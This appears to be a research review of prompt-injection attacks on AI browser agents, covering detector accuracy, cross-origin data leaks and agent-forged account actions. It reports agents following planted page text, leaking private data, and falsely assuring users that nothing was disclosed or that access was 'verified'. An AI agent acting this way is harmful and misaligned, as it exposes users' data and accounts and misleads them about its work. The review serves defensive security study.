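A detector can fail by missing attacks or by flagging harmless pages. Recall is the share of attacked pages that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here on a scale of 0 to 100. The result is closer to the lower of the two, so a detector generally cannot score high by flagging everything or almost nothing.

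The false-positive rate is the share of harmless pages that a detector flags. The table gives results on HTML for BrowseSafe-Guard and four general-purpose models that received a written detection policy. Its last two columns apply these results to 100,000 pages, 100 of them attacked, using recall calculated from the published scores.

| Detector | F1 score | False-positive rate | Attacks caught, out of 100 | False alarms on 99,900 clean pages |
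|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 1.35% | 98 | 1,349 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% | 97 | 14,306 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% | 98 | 20,969 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% | about 80 | 4,026 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 | 1.41% | about 11 | 1,409 |

Llama 3.1 8B raises about as few false alarms as BrowseSafe-Guard, but only because it rarely flags anything. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra catch nearly all injections but also flag far too much harmless content, even though the policy they were given favored a verdict of safe unless malicious intent was clear.

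BrowseSafe-Guard is also much cheaper to run, which matters for software that must check every page. Zhang and colleagues put its cost at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $18.95 to $180.61 for the frontier models.

But its false-positive rate is lowest on HTML, rising to 5.77% on the accessibility tree and 7.40% on Markdown. The version of the page also affects which attacks a detector notices. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.70% of attacks in its best single text version, but 87.68% when a flag in any of the three text versions counted. Checking several versions should also add false alarms, since a clean page has more chances to trigger one.

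### Rare attacks and frequent false alarms

Half the pages in the BrowseSafe++ test are attacked, but nearly all pages on the web are clean, so a larger share of alarms would be false there. If 1 page in 1,000 is attacked, BrowseSafe-Guard would raise about 98 true alarms and 1,349 false ones per 100,000 pages, so only about 1 alarm in 15 would be real. For GPT-6 Astra, about 1 in 150 would be real.

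The detector's precision drops from almost 99% in the test to just under 7% in this example only because clean pages outnumber attacked ones by 999 to 1. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real. Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter setting that cuts the rate on HTML to 0.83% and still catches about 97% of attacks, but it would raise about 829 false alarms here.

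The figure of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption. If attacks were as rare as in the archive scan by Khodayari and colleagues, 100,000 pages would include less than one page with an attack on average, and the number of false alarms would hardly change. Agents that read mailboxes and shared documents may well encounter attacks more often than a crawler does, but no published study measures the rate.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent does next. A warning that the user can dismiss is only a nuisance, but people will soon learn to dismiss warnings that are wrong 14 times out of 15. Blocking the page can make the task fail. When Zhang and colleagues had BrowseSafe-Guard replace flagged pages with a notice, an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed 91.21% of harmless tasks, down from 97.85%.

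False alarms affect long tasks most, because each new page is another chance for one. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over *n* clean pages is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*, where *f* is the false-positive rate. For ten pages, this is about 13% for BrowseSafe-Guard on HTML and 79% for GPT-6 Astra. Errors may instead cluster on certain kinds of page, in which case they would affect fewer tasks.

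Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this effect on a related kind of agent, which calls tools such as email and banking services and reads what they return. Liu collected 339 tool outputs from 97 harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks. ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, flagged 30.1% of the outputs, which would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks. Another detector, PIGuard, classified a message confirming a password change as an attack with full confidence. Such errors are avoidable, since the Horizon-Labs detector flagged none of the 339 outputs.

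### High scores that do not carry over

BrowseSafe-Guard was trained and tested on different pages from the same collection, all selected, rewritten and checked by the same pipeline. The general-purpose models had no such training, so the comparison favours the small detector. Liu's results suggest that this kind of advantage can be very large.

Liu ran fifteen detectors on three test sets and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless inputs. One detector, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in a set called BIPIA and 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The training data also included most of the attack texts from a third collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed those texts inside longer tool outputs, PIGuard caught them no more often than texts it had not been trained on. Training on inputs of the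 same form as the test inputs seems to have helped PIGuard more than training on the same attack texts.

The detectors' rankings also changed between tests. Liu compared them using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. When the detectors were ranked by detection, tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, and 0.28 between AgentDojo and a second set of agent tasks. When they were ranked by false alarms, it was 0.67 between the two sets of agent tasks. A developer could therefore learn something about false alarms from a published test, but would need to measure detection on the pages their own agent reads. Liu's fifteen detectors did not include BrowseSafe-Guard, so how far its score would fall elsewhere is unknown.

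Some attacks may be undetectable from the page alone. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on 8,400 professional-looking emails. The emails came in pairs that differed in a single clause, which asserted authority in one version and was neutral in the other. Neither version used the stock phrases that such detectors learn to find. Prompt Guard scored a randomly chosen authority-asserting email higher than a randomly chosen neutral one 43% of the time, and Prompt Guard 2 did so 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

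It is debatable whether the detectors should have flagged these emails. An email that says the finance department has approved a payment may be a lie or ordinary office business. The experiment also varied what the user had authorised, from reading only to taking action, and the same clause can be harmless in one case and an attack in the other. A detector that never sees the user's request cannot tell these cases apart. Even when Liu gave the request to two general-purpose models acting as judges, they caught only 54% to 78% of injections on the two sets of agent tasks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors.

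### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models that can recognise an injection also ignore it while working. They gave each of fifteen models the Markdown version of an attacked page and asked whether it contained an injection. In a separate test, they had the same model act as an agent and carry out a user's task on that page, then used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the agent had followed the injection.

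The models followed an injection in 11,035 cases. In 8,182 of them (74.15%), the same model had flagged the page as an attack in the detection test.

The 74% is a share of the cases where the model went wrong, not of all the injections that models recognised. GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed the injection on 1.59% of pages. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19.74%, although it is one of the best models at detecting injections. Llama 3.1 8B more often failed by missing the injection and then following it, which happened on 18.95% of pages.

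The published scores imply that the fifteen models flagged, on average, about 78% of all attacked pages in Markdown. Among the cases where the agent gave in, flagged pages made up 74%, only slightly less. If recognising an attack protected an agent, that share should be much lower. The comparison is rough because it pools very different models, but it gives little sign that recognition in one setting carries over to the other.

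The most likely reason is that the models were doing different tasks. The detection prompt defines prompt injection, gives examples and asks for a verdict. The agent's prompt doesn't mention injections and tells the model to complete the user's request without pausing for confirmation.

The summarising experiment by Khodayari and colleagues supports this explanation. They did not ask any of their 13 models to look for attacks. Commercial closed models pointed out the injection in 25.1% of runs and small open models in 4.8%. Both rates are far below the detection rates of the better models in BrowseSafe++. The small open models were also the most likely to follow the injection, doing so in 4.2% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the commercial closed models.

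Models occasionally comply with an injection they have identified. In six of 5,200 runs, a model did both in the same response. One switched to German as the page demanded, and others returned the requested output with a warning about the page.

Zhang and colleagues define following an injection broadly, so their figures look worse than a count of successful attacks would. Any movement towards the injected instruction counts, including a tone or format that only the injection requested. An agent that answers the user's question correctly but in the style of a pirate has followed the injection, even though it has done no serious harm.

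### Injections that attackers revise

The study's stricter measure counts an attack as successful only if it achieves the attacker's whole goal. By that measure, unchanged injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model, and revised ones on 30.66 to 95.41%.

A low attack success rate on a fixed test set is therefore not an upper limit on the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. It also may not show which agent is safer. Unchanged injections succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, at 0.49%, compared with 2.05% for Claude Sonnet 5. Revised injections succeeded 65.23% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 30.66% against Sonnet 5. Kimi K2's rate was 0.59% with unchanged injections, but with revised ones it was the highest of the seven models tested.

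Fixed test sets are still useful for measuring false alarms and checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness. They also reflect attackers who copy a template and leave it on a page, which accounts for most of the injections found in the web scans. But they go out of date. The injections Zhang and colleagues collected between January and September 2026 included 133 combinations of attack type, placement and goal that had not appeared in 2025.

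Revised attacks succeeded more often when they aimed to change the agent's answer than when they aimed to make the agent change something else, such as a file or a message. Against Sonnet 5, they succeeded on 40.57% of tasks of the first kind and 7.90% of the second. Against GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.43% and 28.52%. The weaker models were more vulnerable to both kinds of attack, and 91.41% of attempts to make Kimi K2 change something succeeded.

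BrowseSafe-Guard, a detector placed in front of the agent, blocked 94.53% of the pages with unchanged injections. When attackers revised the injections, it lowered their success rate against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite only from 93.55% to 84.18%, mostly because the revised versions got past it.

Users would have had trouble noticing many of these attacks. The agent protected by BrowseSafe-Guard made the change the attacker wanted in 194 cases, and in 182 of them it also completed the user's task.

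## Agents that carry private data from one site to another

Suppose the user with the long forum thread asks the agent to find a hotel booking in the mailbox, then to post a question about the hotel in the thread. The agent's running record still contains the email when it writes the comment. If the comment includes the booking number, private data has moved from the webmail site's origin to the forum's, where every member can read it. The browser doesn't block this because no script on the forum accessed the mailbox.

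Wang and colleagues call the page that data comes from the "source" and the page that receives it the "sink". The same-origin policy stops a script on the sink from reading the source, but the browser lets an agent read the source and later type the data into the sink, as a user would. Between these steps, the data is in the model's context (everything the model receives as input), where the browser does not label text by origin. The agent may also have summarised the data or calculated something from it, so searching outgoing text for copied passages would miss some transfers.

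Banning all transfers of data between sites would remove much of the reason for having an agent. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, describes a user of BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, who has a news article open in one tab and Gmail in another. The user asks the agent to email a summary of the article, which requires moving content between origins.

### Requested, mistaken and induced transfers

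In the Gmail example, the user chose what to send and where. A transfer is mistaken when the agent discloses something the user did not mean to share, even though nobody has tampered with a page. A transfer is induced when text on a page leads the agent to make it. The agent's clicks and keystrokes can be identical in all three cases, so a safeguard that checks only these actions cannot distinguish the cases.

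*SPILLage* (2026) uses the term "natural oversharing" for cases where an agent passes on personal details that a task does not need, without being manipulated into it. For example, a user might give an agent access to their email, calendar and chat history and ask it to find affordable glucose test strips, although the shop needs very little of that information.

An agent can reveal private data through the options it selects, even if it types nothing. *AgentTell* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to look up their role in a trade union's member list and then register them for a community event. The user also tells the agent not to reveal other accounts or personal details to any website. The event's site offers registration through several organisations, including the union, or without one. If the agent picks the union, the site's access log records the user's affiliation.

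The experiments tested the Browser Use agent with six models and 20 kinds of private fact. In 61.1% of 7,630 sessions, agents that had learned a fact on the first site chose the option that revealed it on the second, even though an option that revealed nothing was always available and completed the task equally well. Agents that had learned a different fact chose the same revealing option only 1.2% of the time, so a general preference for those options does not explain the result.

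In 18.1% of the sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share what it had learned, but it still revealed the fact in 56.7% of those sessions. After about a third of the leaks, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing personal.

Some of these transfers are less clearly mistakes than others. One task asks the agent to find resources relevant to the user, and a person might also open the page for clinicians without thinking that this reveals their job. The models seem to overlook this kind of disclosure too. In one session, Claude opened a guide for the user's subscription plan, then said it had used the plan's name only internally, to choose the guide. Agents were much more careful about actions that resemble disclosure, such as linking a bank or a health provider, and rarely leaked the facts those actions would reveal. The websites were simple and synthetic.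 The software also kept the full history between sites, so agents that summarise or clear their history may leak less.

*GapLeak* describes a kind of leak that falls between a mistake and an attack. A web form asks for something the user has not supplied, such as a detail from an old order. A person might leave the field blank, but an agent trying to finish the form may search the user's accounts or files for the answer and find other private information too. Helper text beside the optional fields then suggests that more detail would be useful, and the agent adds some of what it found.

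The site's owner may have designed the form to collect this information, but everything on it is visible and relevant to the task. Across three agents and six models, the average rate of unauthorised disclosure was about 37%. Telling agents to use only the sources the user had approved reduced disclosure but didn't eliminate it, and task completion fell to 30%. Some of the sources were local files and calendars, so not every disclosure went from one website to another. Legitimate sites also request more information than they need, so it is hard to tell from the form alone whether anyone induced the transfer.

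### Four kinds of boundary crossing

A January 2026 threat model from Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones. The first is the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state. The second is third-party servers, including those that run the model. The third is the websites the user visits, each treated as a separate zone. The fourth is the external network, which covers everything else, including attackers' sites. Trail of Bits classes four kinds of data transfer between these zones as violations.

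| Class | What moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted content enters the chat context | The agent reads a hostile forum comment |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Private data from a site enters the chat context | The agent reads the user's mailbox |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Data from the chat context changes the user's state on a site or in the browser | The agent logs the user in to an account |
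| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Data from the chat context goes out in a request | The agent opens a web address that contains the booking number |

An agent can transfer data between sites by mistake with only CTX_IN and CTX_OUT. An attacker who wants to induce the transfer also needs INJECTION, to choose what the agent fetches and where it sends it. REV_CTX_IN matters more for actions forged in the user's session than for leaks.

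If the model runs on a provider's servers, CTX_IN sends the mailbox's contents to that provider before any attacker is involved, a transfer that users may overlook.

In one demonstration, Trail of Bits used a hostile document to make an agent open a second site where the user was signed in. The agent read a personal detail there, then opened a web address containing it. This worked because the agents reused the user's cookies for pages they opened themselves. In another demonstration, the agent searched for nearby restaurants and worked out the user's city from the personalised results, although the user had not typed it anywhere.

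In a third demonstration, an attacker sent the user a hostile direct message on Instagram. When the user asked the agent to summarise their messages, it collected contact names or snippets of other messages and sent them out. All the messages were on the same origin, so a rule against reading across origins would not have prevented this.

Restricting which addresses an agent may contact did not reliably stop these leaks either. Trail of Bits got data out through permitted services, because even a failed lookup or a search query can carry information to someone monitoring it.

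Trail of Bits's classes are useful for sorting data paths, but it gives no success rates. It also does not name the products it attacked, saying that the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so readers cannot tell which browsers are affected.

### What seven agentic browsers could read

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, at the University of Washington, tested named products. They embedded a page from one domain in a page from another, each with a different statement about the animals that a fictional Alice likes. Only the embedded page mentioned horses, so an agent that mentioned them when asked about the outer page must have read the embedded one. The same test worked for other tabs and hidden elements.

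The researchers recorded a yes in the table if an agent performed an action even once. When an agent would not do what they asked, they tried at least three more times in fresh chats. A no therefore means the agent did not perform the action in these tests, though it might still have been able to.

| Agent | Frames from other origins | Tabs from other origins | Hidden elements | Masked passwords | Types into pages at the user's request |
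|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | Yes | No | With permission, by switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | No | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | Yes |
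| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

The products follow different policies. Copilot read every open tab without asking permission but showed no sign of detecting frames. Comet read content from other origins in frames but not in tabs.

A password field shows dots on screen, but the DOM holds the characters. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could both report what a user had typed into such a field. An agent can therefore read a password before the user sends it to any site.

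These two agents seemed to read frames from other origins only through screenshots, since they missed text that needed scrolling inside the frame. Browsers keep such frames separate in the DOM, but a screenshot combines everything on the screen into one image and doesn't record which origin supplied which part. An agent can therefore read content from another origin despite that separation.

An agent can also carry over data from pages that are no longer open. Near the end of the experiments, Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked Comet for all the animals Alice likes, and it listed seven, drawn from past conversations and pages. Atlas and Chrome with Gemini also carried chat history from one tab to another, though sometimes inconsistently. Shared history can also carry false information, which is the basis of memory poisoning.

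The risk also depends on whether the model never receives a frame's text or receives it and doesn't use it. Firefox's summary button sends the model only the outer page's text, with no sign that a frame exists, so no wording on the page can make the model reveal the frame's contents. Atlas outside Agent Mode may be different. It sometimes included text from frames in early trials, but not in the later, official tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that the model was still receiving the text but not using it, in which case a well-written injection might get the model to reveal it.

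### The data theft on ChatGPT Atlas

An attacker who wants to move data from one origin to another through a page needs an agent that can read across origins, can write to a page, and will follow the attacker's text. Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed all three on Atlas in Agent Mode. The user opened a page that embedded a frame from another origin and asked the agent for a summary. Text on the page led the agent to include the frame's contents and enter the summary into a form, which then submitted itself to the attacker's server. They also demonstrated the reverse attack, in which a hostile frame took data from the page around it.

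Chrome with Gemini in Auto Browse, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the first two conditions, since they could read frames and type into pages, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not find an injection that worked on them. In a simple test, the user asked each agent to do whatever the page said. Atlas in Agent Mode complied and the other three refused. These refusals are weak evidence of safety because the study did not try to develop sophisticated injections.

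How much the attack could steal depends on which page is hostile. Many sensitive sites block other sites from displaying their pages in a frame. Browsers and sites also restrict cookies in embedded pages, so a bank's page in a frame may show only what a signed-out visitor would see. An attacker who embeds a bank's page and waits for the agent to summarize it would often get no private data.

A hostile frame inside a sensitive page avoids both obstacles, because the user has opened the outer page normally and is signed in to it. The University of Washington's news report compares this to an advertisement on an email site taking information from the user's emails. The attack still works only if the site carries outside content and the user asks the agent about the page while the hostile frame is there.

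The vendors had more than 60 days' notice before publication. According to the paper, Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the findings and sent thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when the paper was published. The university's later news report says that Perplexity also declined the report, and that Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. The study's FAQ, dated 15 April 2026, lists Firefox both as having declined and as not having replied, so one entry is presumably a mistake. None of these accounts mentions a fix. Microsoft, whose Copilot was among the more restricted agents, helped to fund the research.

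OpenAI's objection is partly valid, since the demonstration used a simplified injection on the researchers' own test pages. But the study's main finding is about where data can go once an injection works. A better injection would add little to that finding, and even if an agent refused one particular injection, data could still take the same path if another worked.

Nobody can now repeat the test on a current version of Atlas. *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that OpenAI would close the browser on 9 August 2026. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026), some of Atlas's agentic features were to move to the ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension. The Atlas results do not show how the app or extension handles frames or passwords.

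### How often agents carry the data across

The Washington study established which paths exist but not how often an attack along them succeeds. Wang and colleagues built SOPBench, a set of tests published in June 2026, to measure that.

SOPBench pairs ten kinds of source page, including banking, email, insurance and pharmacy accounts, with five kinds of sink, modelled on X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, for a total of 50 pairs. GPT-5.4 generated most of the pages, so the tests exposed no real person's data.

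In the main tests, the user first asks the agent to do something with private information on the source page. The user then goes to the sink page and asks for an ordinary task, such as replying to a comment. An attacker has planted text on the sink page to make the agent write the private information into its reply. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes the exact data the attacker wanted, so a partial or reworded leak does not count.

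Wang and colleagues tested three open-source agents, VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS, each with GPT-5.4-mini, OpenAI o3 and GPT-5.4. They also tested Comet with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Atlas with GPT-5.5. They ran the open-source agents 100 times on each pair of pages, but ran Comet and Atlas only three times because someone had to operate them by hand.

#### Violations without an attacker

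A smaller test, run only on BrowserOS, used no hostile text. The researchers embedded the source page in a frame on the sink page, and the user asked BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page in a text box on the sink page. BrowserOS copied the frame's private data into the box in every run, with all three models and all nine pairs of pages.

This 100% rate is less alarming than it looks because the user asked for the whole page, so the transfer is close to one the user requested. Wang and colleagues count it as a violation because the user never asked to move data between origins and may not have realised that the frame belonged to another site. The test also requires a private page to load in a frame with the user's data showing, which many real sites prevent.

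Wang and colleagues saw no violations when BrowserOS visited the source and sink pages one after the other with no planted text. *AgentTell* found leaks in most sessions where an agent went from one site to the next. The two results are compatible because SOPBench checks for private data that the agent has written out word for word, while *AgentTell* checks which option the agent clicked. Together they suggest that agents not under attack seldom paste private records into unrelated pages, but do use what they know about the user to make choices.

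#### Violations under attack

With planted text, the results varied widely by pair of pages. For BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 and hand-written injections, the rate was lowest, at 3%, for data sent from a recruitment portal to Reddit, and reached 100% for data sent from most sources to a Google Form. Averaged over the ten sources, it was about 20% for Reddit and 98% for Google Forms.

The gap has at least two possible explanations. Forms usually ask for information, so a request for personal details looks normal on a form but odd in a Reddit thread. The attacker also owns the form and controls all of its content, but can only post on Reddit. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but under either one, an average over all 50 pairs would be a poor guide to the risk on a particular site.

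The low figures also depend on the attacker making little effort. In a second round, one model repeatedly rewrote the planted text while another scored how well each version worked on the agent. The rate for the recruitment portal and Reddit rose from 3% to 49%, even though BrowserOS's standing instructions already warned the model about prompt injection.

Comet and Atlas were vulnerable too. Across all pairs, Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hand-written injections, fitted to the surrounding page, caused all of these leaks. The totals are more reliable than the rates for individual pairs, which were run only three times each. An attack that succeeds in all three runs could have a true success rate as low as about 30%.

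The Comet results support Roesner and Kohlbrenner's warning against reading too much into a refusal. Comet had refused their simple page instruction a few months earlier, but in SOPBench it followed the planted text in more than half of its runs. The SOPBench setting does help the attacker, because the agent has recently handled the data the attacker wants and the user has just asked it to write something on the hostile page. This attack would be harder against a user who never uses private accounts and public forums in the same session.

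Most of the pages were imitations, which might have made the agents less careful, so Wang and colleagues repeated some of the tests with BrowserOS on saved copies of real pages. The rates in those tests ranged from 40% to 100%. Wang and colleagues also built a defence called SOPGuard, which labels data by origin and asks the user before the agent writes it elsewhere.

### When the conversation itself leaks

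Source and sink describe data moving from a mailbox to a forum well, but they fit less well in a case that Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* described in June 2026. Brave asked Tabstack, a Mozilla cloud service that lets AI agents browse and act on the web, to summarise a page that contained hidden text. The agent went to a form on another domain, filled it with the conversation history and submitted it to a server that Brave controlled. It never produced the summary.

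Brave reported the flaw on 13 May 2026, and Mozilla confirmed it the next day. On 1 June, Mozilla said it had fixed the flaw, and Brave checked the fix. Brave gives no version number or success rate. It notes that Tabstack accepts a written restriction on what the agent may do, but sets none by default.

In Trail of Bits' terms, this was INJECTION followed by CTX_OUT. The attack did not need CTX_IN, because the agent took nothing from a private account. The attack leaked the user's original message and the record of the task so far. In Brave's test that was a request to summarise a page, which is hardly sensitive. In a longer session, the same record could include a booking number from the mailbox, or a medical question that the user had typed to the agent but never entered on any website.

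The booking number came from an identifiable site, so software could in principle label it and stop the agent from sending it elsewhere. The medical question came from the user's conversation with the agent and has no web origin. A rule that only compares website origins would not cover it, even though the user may consider it more private than anything in the mailbox. To protect it, the agent's software would have to treat the conversation as a source of private data too.

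## Actions forged through the agent in the user's session

Besides leaking data, an agent that can submit forms can change the user's accounts, for instance by adding a rule that forwards their mail or by approving another company's access to it. Web developers have dealt with a related problem since the 1990s, because any web page can make a visitor's browser send requests to other sites. Their defences check where a request came from, but an agent's request passes these checks because it comes from the expected source.

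### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff had given a compiler permission to write to its home directory so that it could record statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. The compiler also wrote debugging output to any file the user named, and when a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records.

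The operating system had correctly checked that the compiler could write to that directory, and the compiler had put the output where the user asked. Hardy blames the fact that the compiler had authority from both its own permission and the user, but could not specify which it was using for a particular file. A confused deputy is a program that holds one party's authority and misuses it at another party's direction.

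Simple patches did not work well. Banning writes to the directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and banning writes to the billing file alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing its name, and someone with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

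A signed-in browser agent is much like the compiler. The session gives it the user's authority, while a web page can contain instructions about which button to press or which address to enter. Unlike the compiler, a language model can sometimes detect that those instructions conflict with what the user wants.

### Classic request forgery and the Gmail filter

In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), one site makes the user's browser send an unwanted request to another site where the user is signed in. The browser attaches the user's cookies, so the second site treats the request as the user's own. *CORSICA* (Dresen, Kappert and colleagues, 2020) dates such attacks to the 1990s and credits Peter Watkins with naming them in 2001. *Cross-Site Request Forgery* (Valsorda, 2025) classes them as confused deputy attacks, with the browser as the deputy.

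The best-known case involved Gmail. On 25 September 2007, *Google GMail E-mail Hijack Technique* (pdp, 2007) showed that a hostile page could submit a form to Gmail in the background while the visitor was signed in. The form created a mail filter that kept working after the visitor left the page. *Google Gmail cross-site request forgery vulnerability* (Giobbi, 2007), a CERT Coordination Center notice, says such a filter could forward mail and attachments to any address. It cites public reports that Google had dealt with the flaw.

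It is less clear whether the flaw harmed anyone. Barth, Jackson and Mitchell (2008), in *Robust Defenses for Cross-Site Request Forgery*, report that an attacker used it in November 2007 to redirect David Airey's mail and take over his web domain, but a footnote adds that Airey later repudiated the incident.

### What the standard defences check

MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a guide for web developers, lists three conditions for an attack. The site must change something in response to a request, rely only on cookies to recognise the user, and accept requests whose values an attacker can predict. The usual defences remove the second or third condition.

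A CSRF token is a random value that the site puts in its own form, usually in a hidden field. The server accepts a submission only if it includes the right token. Another site can copy the form's layout but can't guess the token, and the same-origin policy prevents it from reading the token from the genuine page. The server can therefore use the token to check whether a request came from a form that the site supplied.

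An origin check determines which site's page started a request. Early versions used the Referer header, in which the browser reports the full address of the previous page, but many networks removed it, probably for privacy. In April 2008, Barth and colleagues bought 283,945 advertisement views and found the header missing from roughly 3 to 11% of unencrypted requests but at most 0.22% of encrypted ones. They proposed a shorter header that gives only the page's origin, and browsers now send it. A newer header shows directly whether a request comes from the same origin, the same site or elsewhere. Valsorda says that all major browsers have supported it since 2023 and that it is now the recommended defence.

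The SameSite cookie setting controls whether the browser attaches a cookie to requests from another site. Under Strict, the browser leaves the cookie out of all such requests. Under Lax, it still includes the cookie when the user follows an ordinary link. MDN recommends SameSite only as a supplement to other defenses, partly because "site" is broader than "origin". Two subdomains of one company count as the same site, so a weakness in one can endanger the other.

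All three defences treat a request from the site's own page as the user's decision. This was reasonable when only a person could fill in the form.

### The agent submits the genuine form

In agent-mediated request forgery, the agent follows instructions in page text and carries out an unwanted action on a site in the user's session. For example, a comment in the forum thread could lead the agent to open the user's webmail settings and add a forwarding filter. The result is the same as in the 2007 Gmail attack, but the agent uses the real settings page.

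The webmail site's settings page contains a valid token, which the browser submits with the rest of the form. The origin check passes because the request starts on the webmail site. SameSite doesn't help either. If the agent arrives through a link on the forum, the browser may withhold a Strict cookie from the first request, and the site will treat the agent as signed out. But the settings form is on the webmail site, so the browser attaches even a Strict cookie when the agent submits it. These defences are working as designed, but they were never meant to establish who decided to fill in the form.

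An agent also gives the attacker abilities that classic CSRF lacks. It can read the settings page, find the right menu and correct a mistake, whereas an attacker who forges a request can't read the reply and must know every value in advance. Signing out may not stop the agent, since Shapira and colleagues note that it can log in again using the browser's autofill. They add that a Content Security Policy, a site's list of permitted script sources, has no effect here because the agent runs its own code and no injected script.

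Four of the agentic browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested could type into pages, so they were capable of forging an action. Classic CSRF also remains a risk for AI products, since one flaw let a web page write to ChatGPT's memory.

Trail of Bits demonstrated a forged login on an agentic browser. The user asked for a summary of a hostile page, and the agent opened a login link on it, which silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, believing the account was their own. Barth and colleagues described the classic version of this attack in 2008, using the example of a shopper who adds a credit card to a dishonest merchant's PayPal account. In another demonstration, Trail of Bits had the agent fill the user's browsing history with sites they had never chosen to visit.

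Two older attacks also end with a click on a genuine page, but a person makes the click.

| Attack | Who or what submits the request | Where | What the attacker supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic CSRF | The user's browser, without the user's knowledge | The attacker's page | The complete request |
| Clickjacking | The user, who thinks the click does something else | The genuine page, inside a frame on the attacker's page | The frame and a disguise for the button |
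| Consent phishing | The user, who has been misled about an application | The genuine consent screen | The application and a reason to approve it |
| Agent-mediated request forgery | The agent | The genuine page, opened normally | Text on a page that the agent reads |

Sites prevent clickjacking by forbidding other sites to display their pages in a frame. Hossen points out that this doesn't affect an agent, which opens the page directly. The consent screen offers some protection against consent phishing because a person can read the request and refuse, but no person sees the screen when an agent presses the button.

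*The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) uses the term "confused-deputy form" for a different attack, in which the user does want the agent to submit a form or make a payment, but hidden fields on a hostile page send the data or money to the attacker. The paper also describes mislabeled buttons, such as one that is labeled as saving a draft but makes a transfer. In both cases, the agent may follow the user's request and still do what the attacker wants.

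### Approvals that nobody asked for

Hossen measured how often page text can make an agent give an outsider lasting access to an account. The runs took place in June, and the study appeared in October 2026. The agents used Browser Use 0.13.0 with either Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, and read pages as text from the DOM, without screenshots.

In the first scenario, a support worker asks the agent to read a page about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A two-sentence note on the page links to an access review that is supposedly holding up the work. The link leads to a consent page on another origin, where an outside application called Billing Export Helper requests access to an account called Billing Workspace. The page imitates OAuth, a standard that lets one application use an account on another service without the account's password. The attack succeeds if the agent presses the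 approval button.

The second scenario concerns a webhook, an address where a service sends notices of new events. The user asks the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide. A note in the guide lists an outside address as still needing registration. If the agent registers it, the service will send the account's billing events to the attacker from then on.

The two tasks differ in how much the user has delegated. A user who asks for a summary has not authorized the agent to approve anything, while a user who asks it to finish the setup has authorized it to register a webhook but has not chosen the address. Both notes present the action as part of the job and contain no instruction to disregard the user.

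Without a defence, the unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs across both models, with 53 approvals and 20 webhook registrations. The consent page showed a code for the requested access that contained the word "privileged". In 10 of the 53 approvals, the page asked the reader to review the details first. In one example, GPT-5.5 told the user, as a report of progress, that it had verified and approved the access.

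When harmless notes replaced the hostile ones, none of 92 runs produced an unauthorised request. This control is weaker than it appears because in 72 of the runs the harmless version of the page had no link to the access review, so the agent had little opportunity to approve it. The other 20 were webhook runs in which the link to the settings page remained, so they are better evidence that the hostile note caused the registrations.

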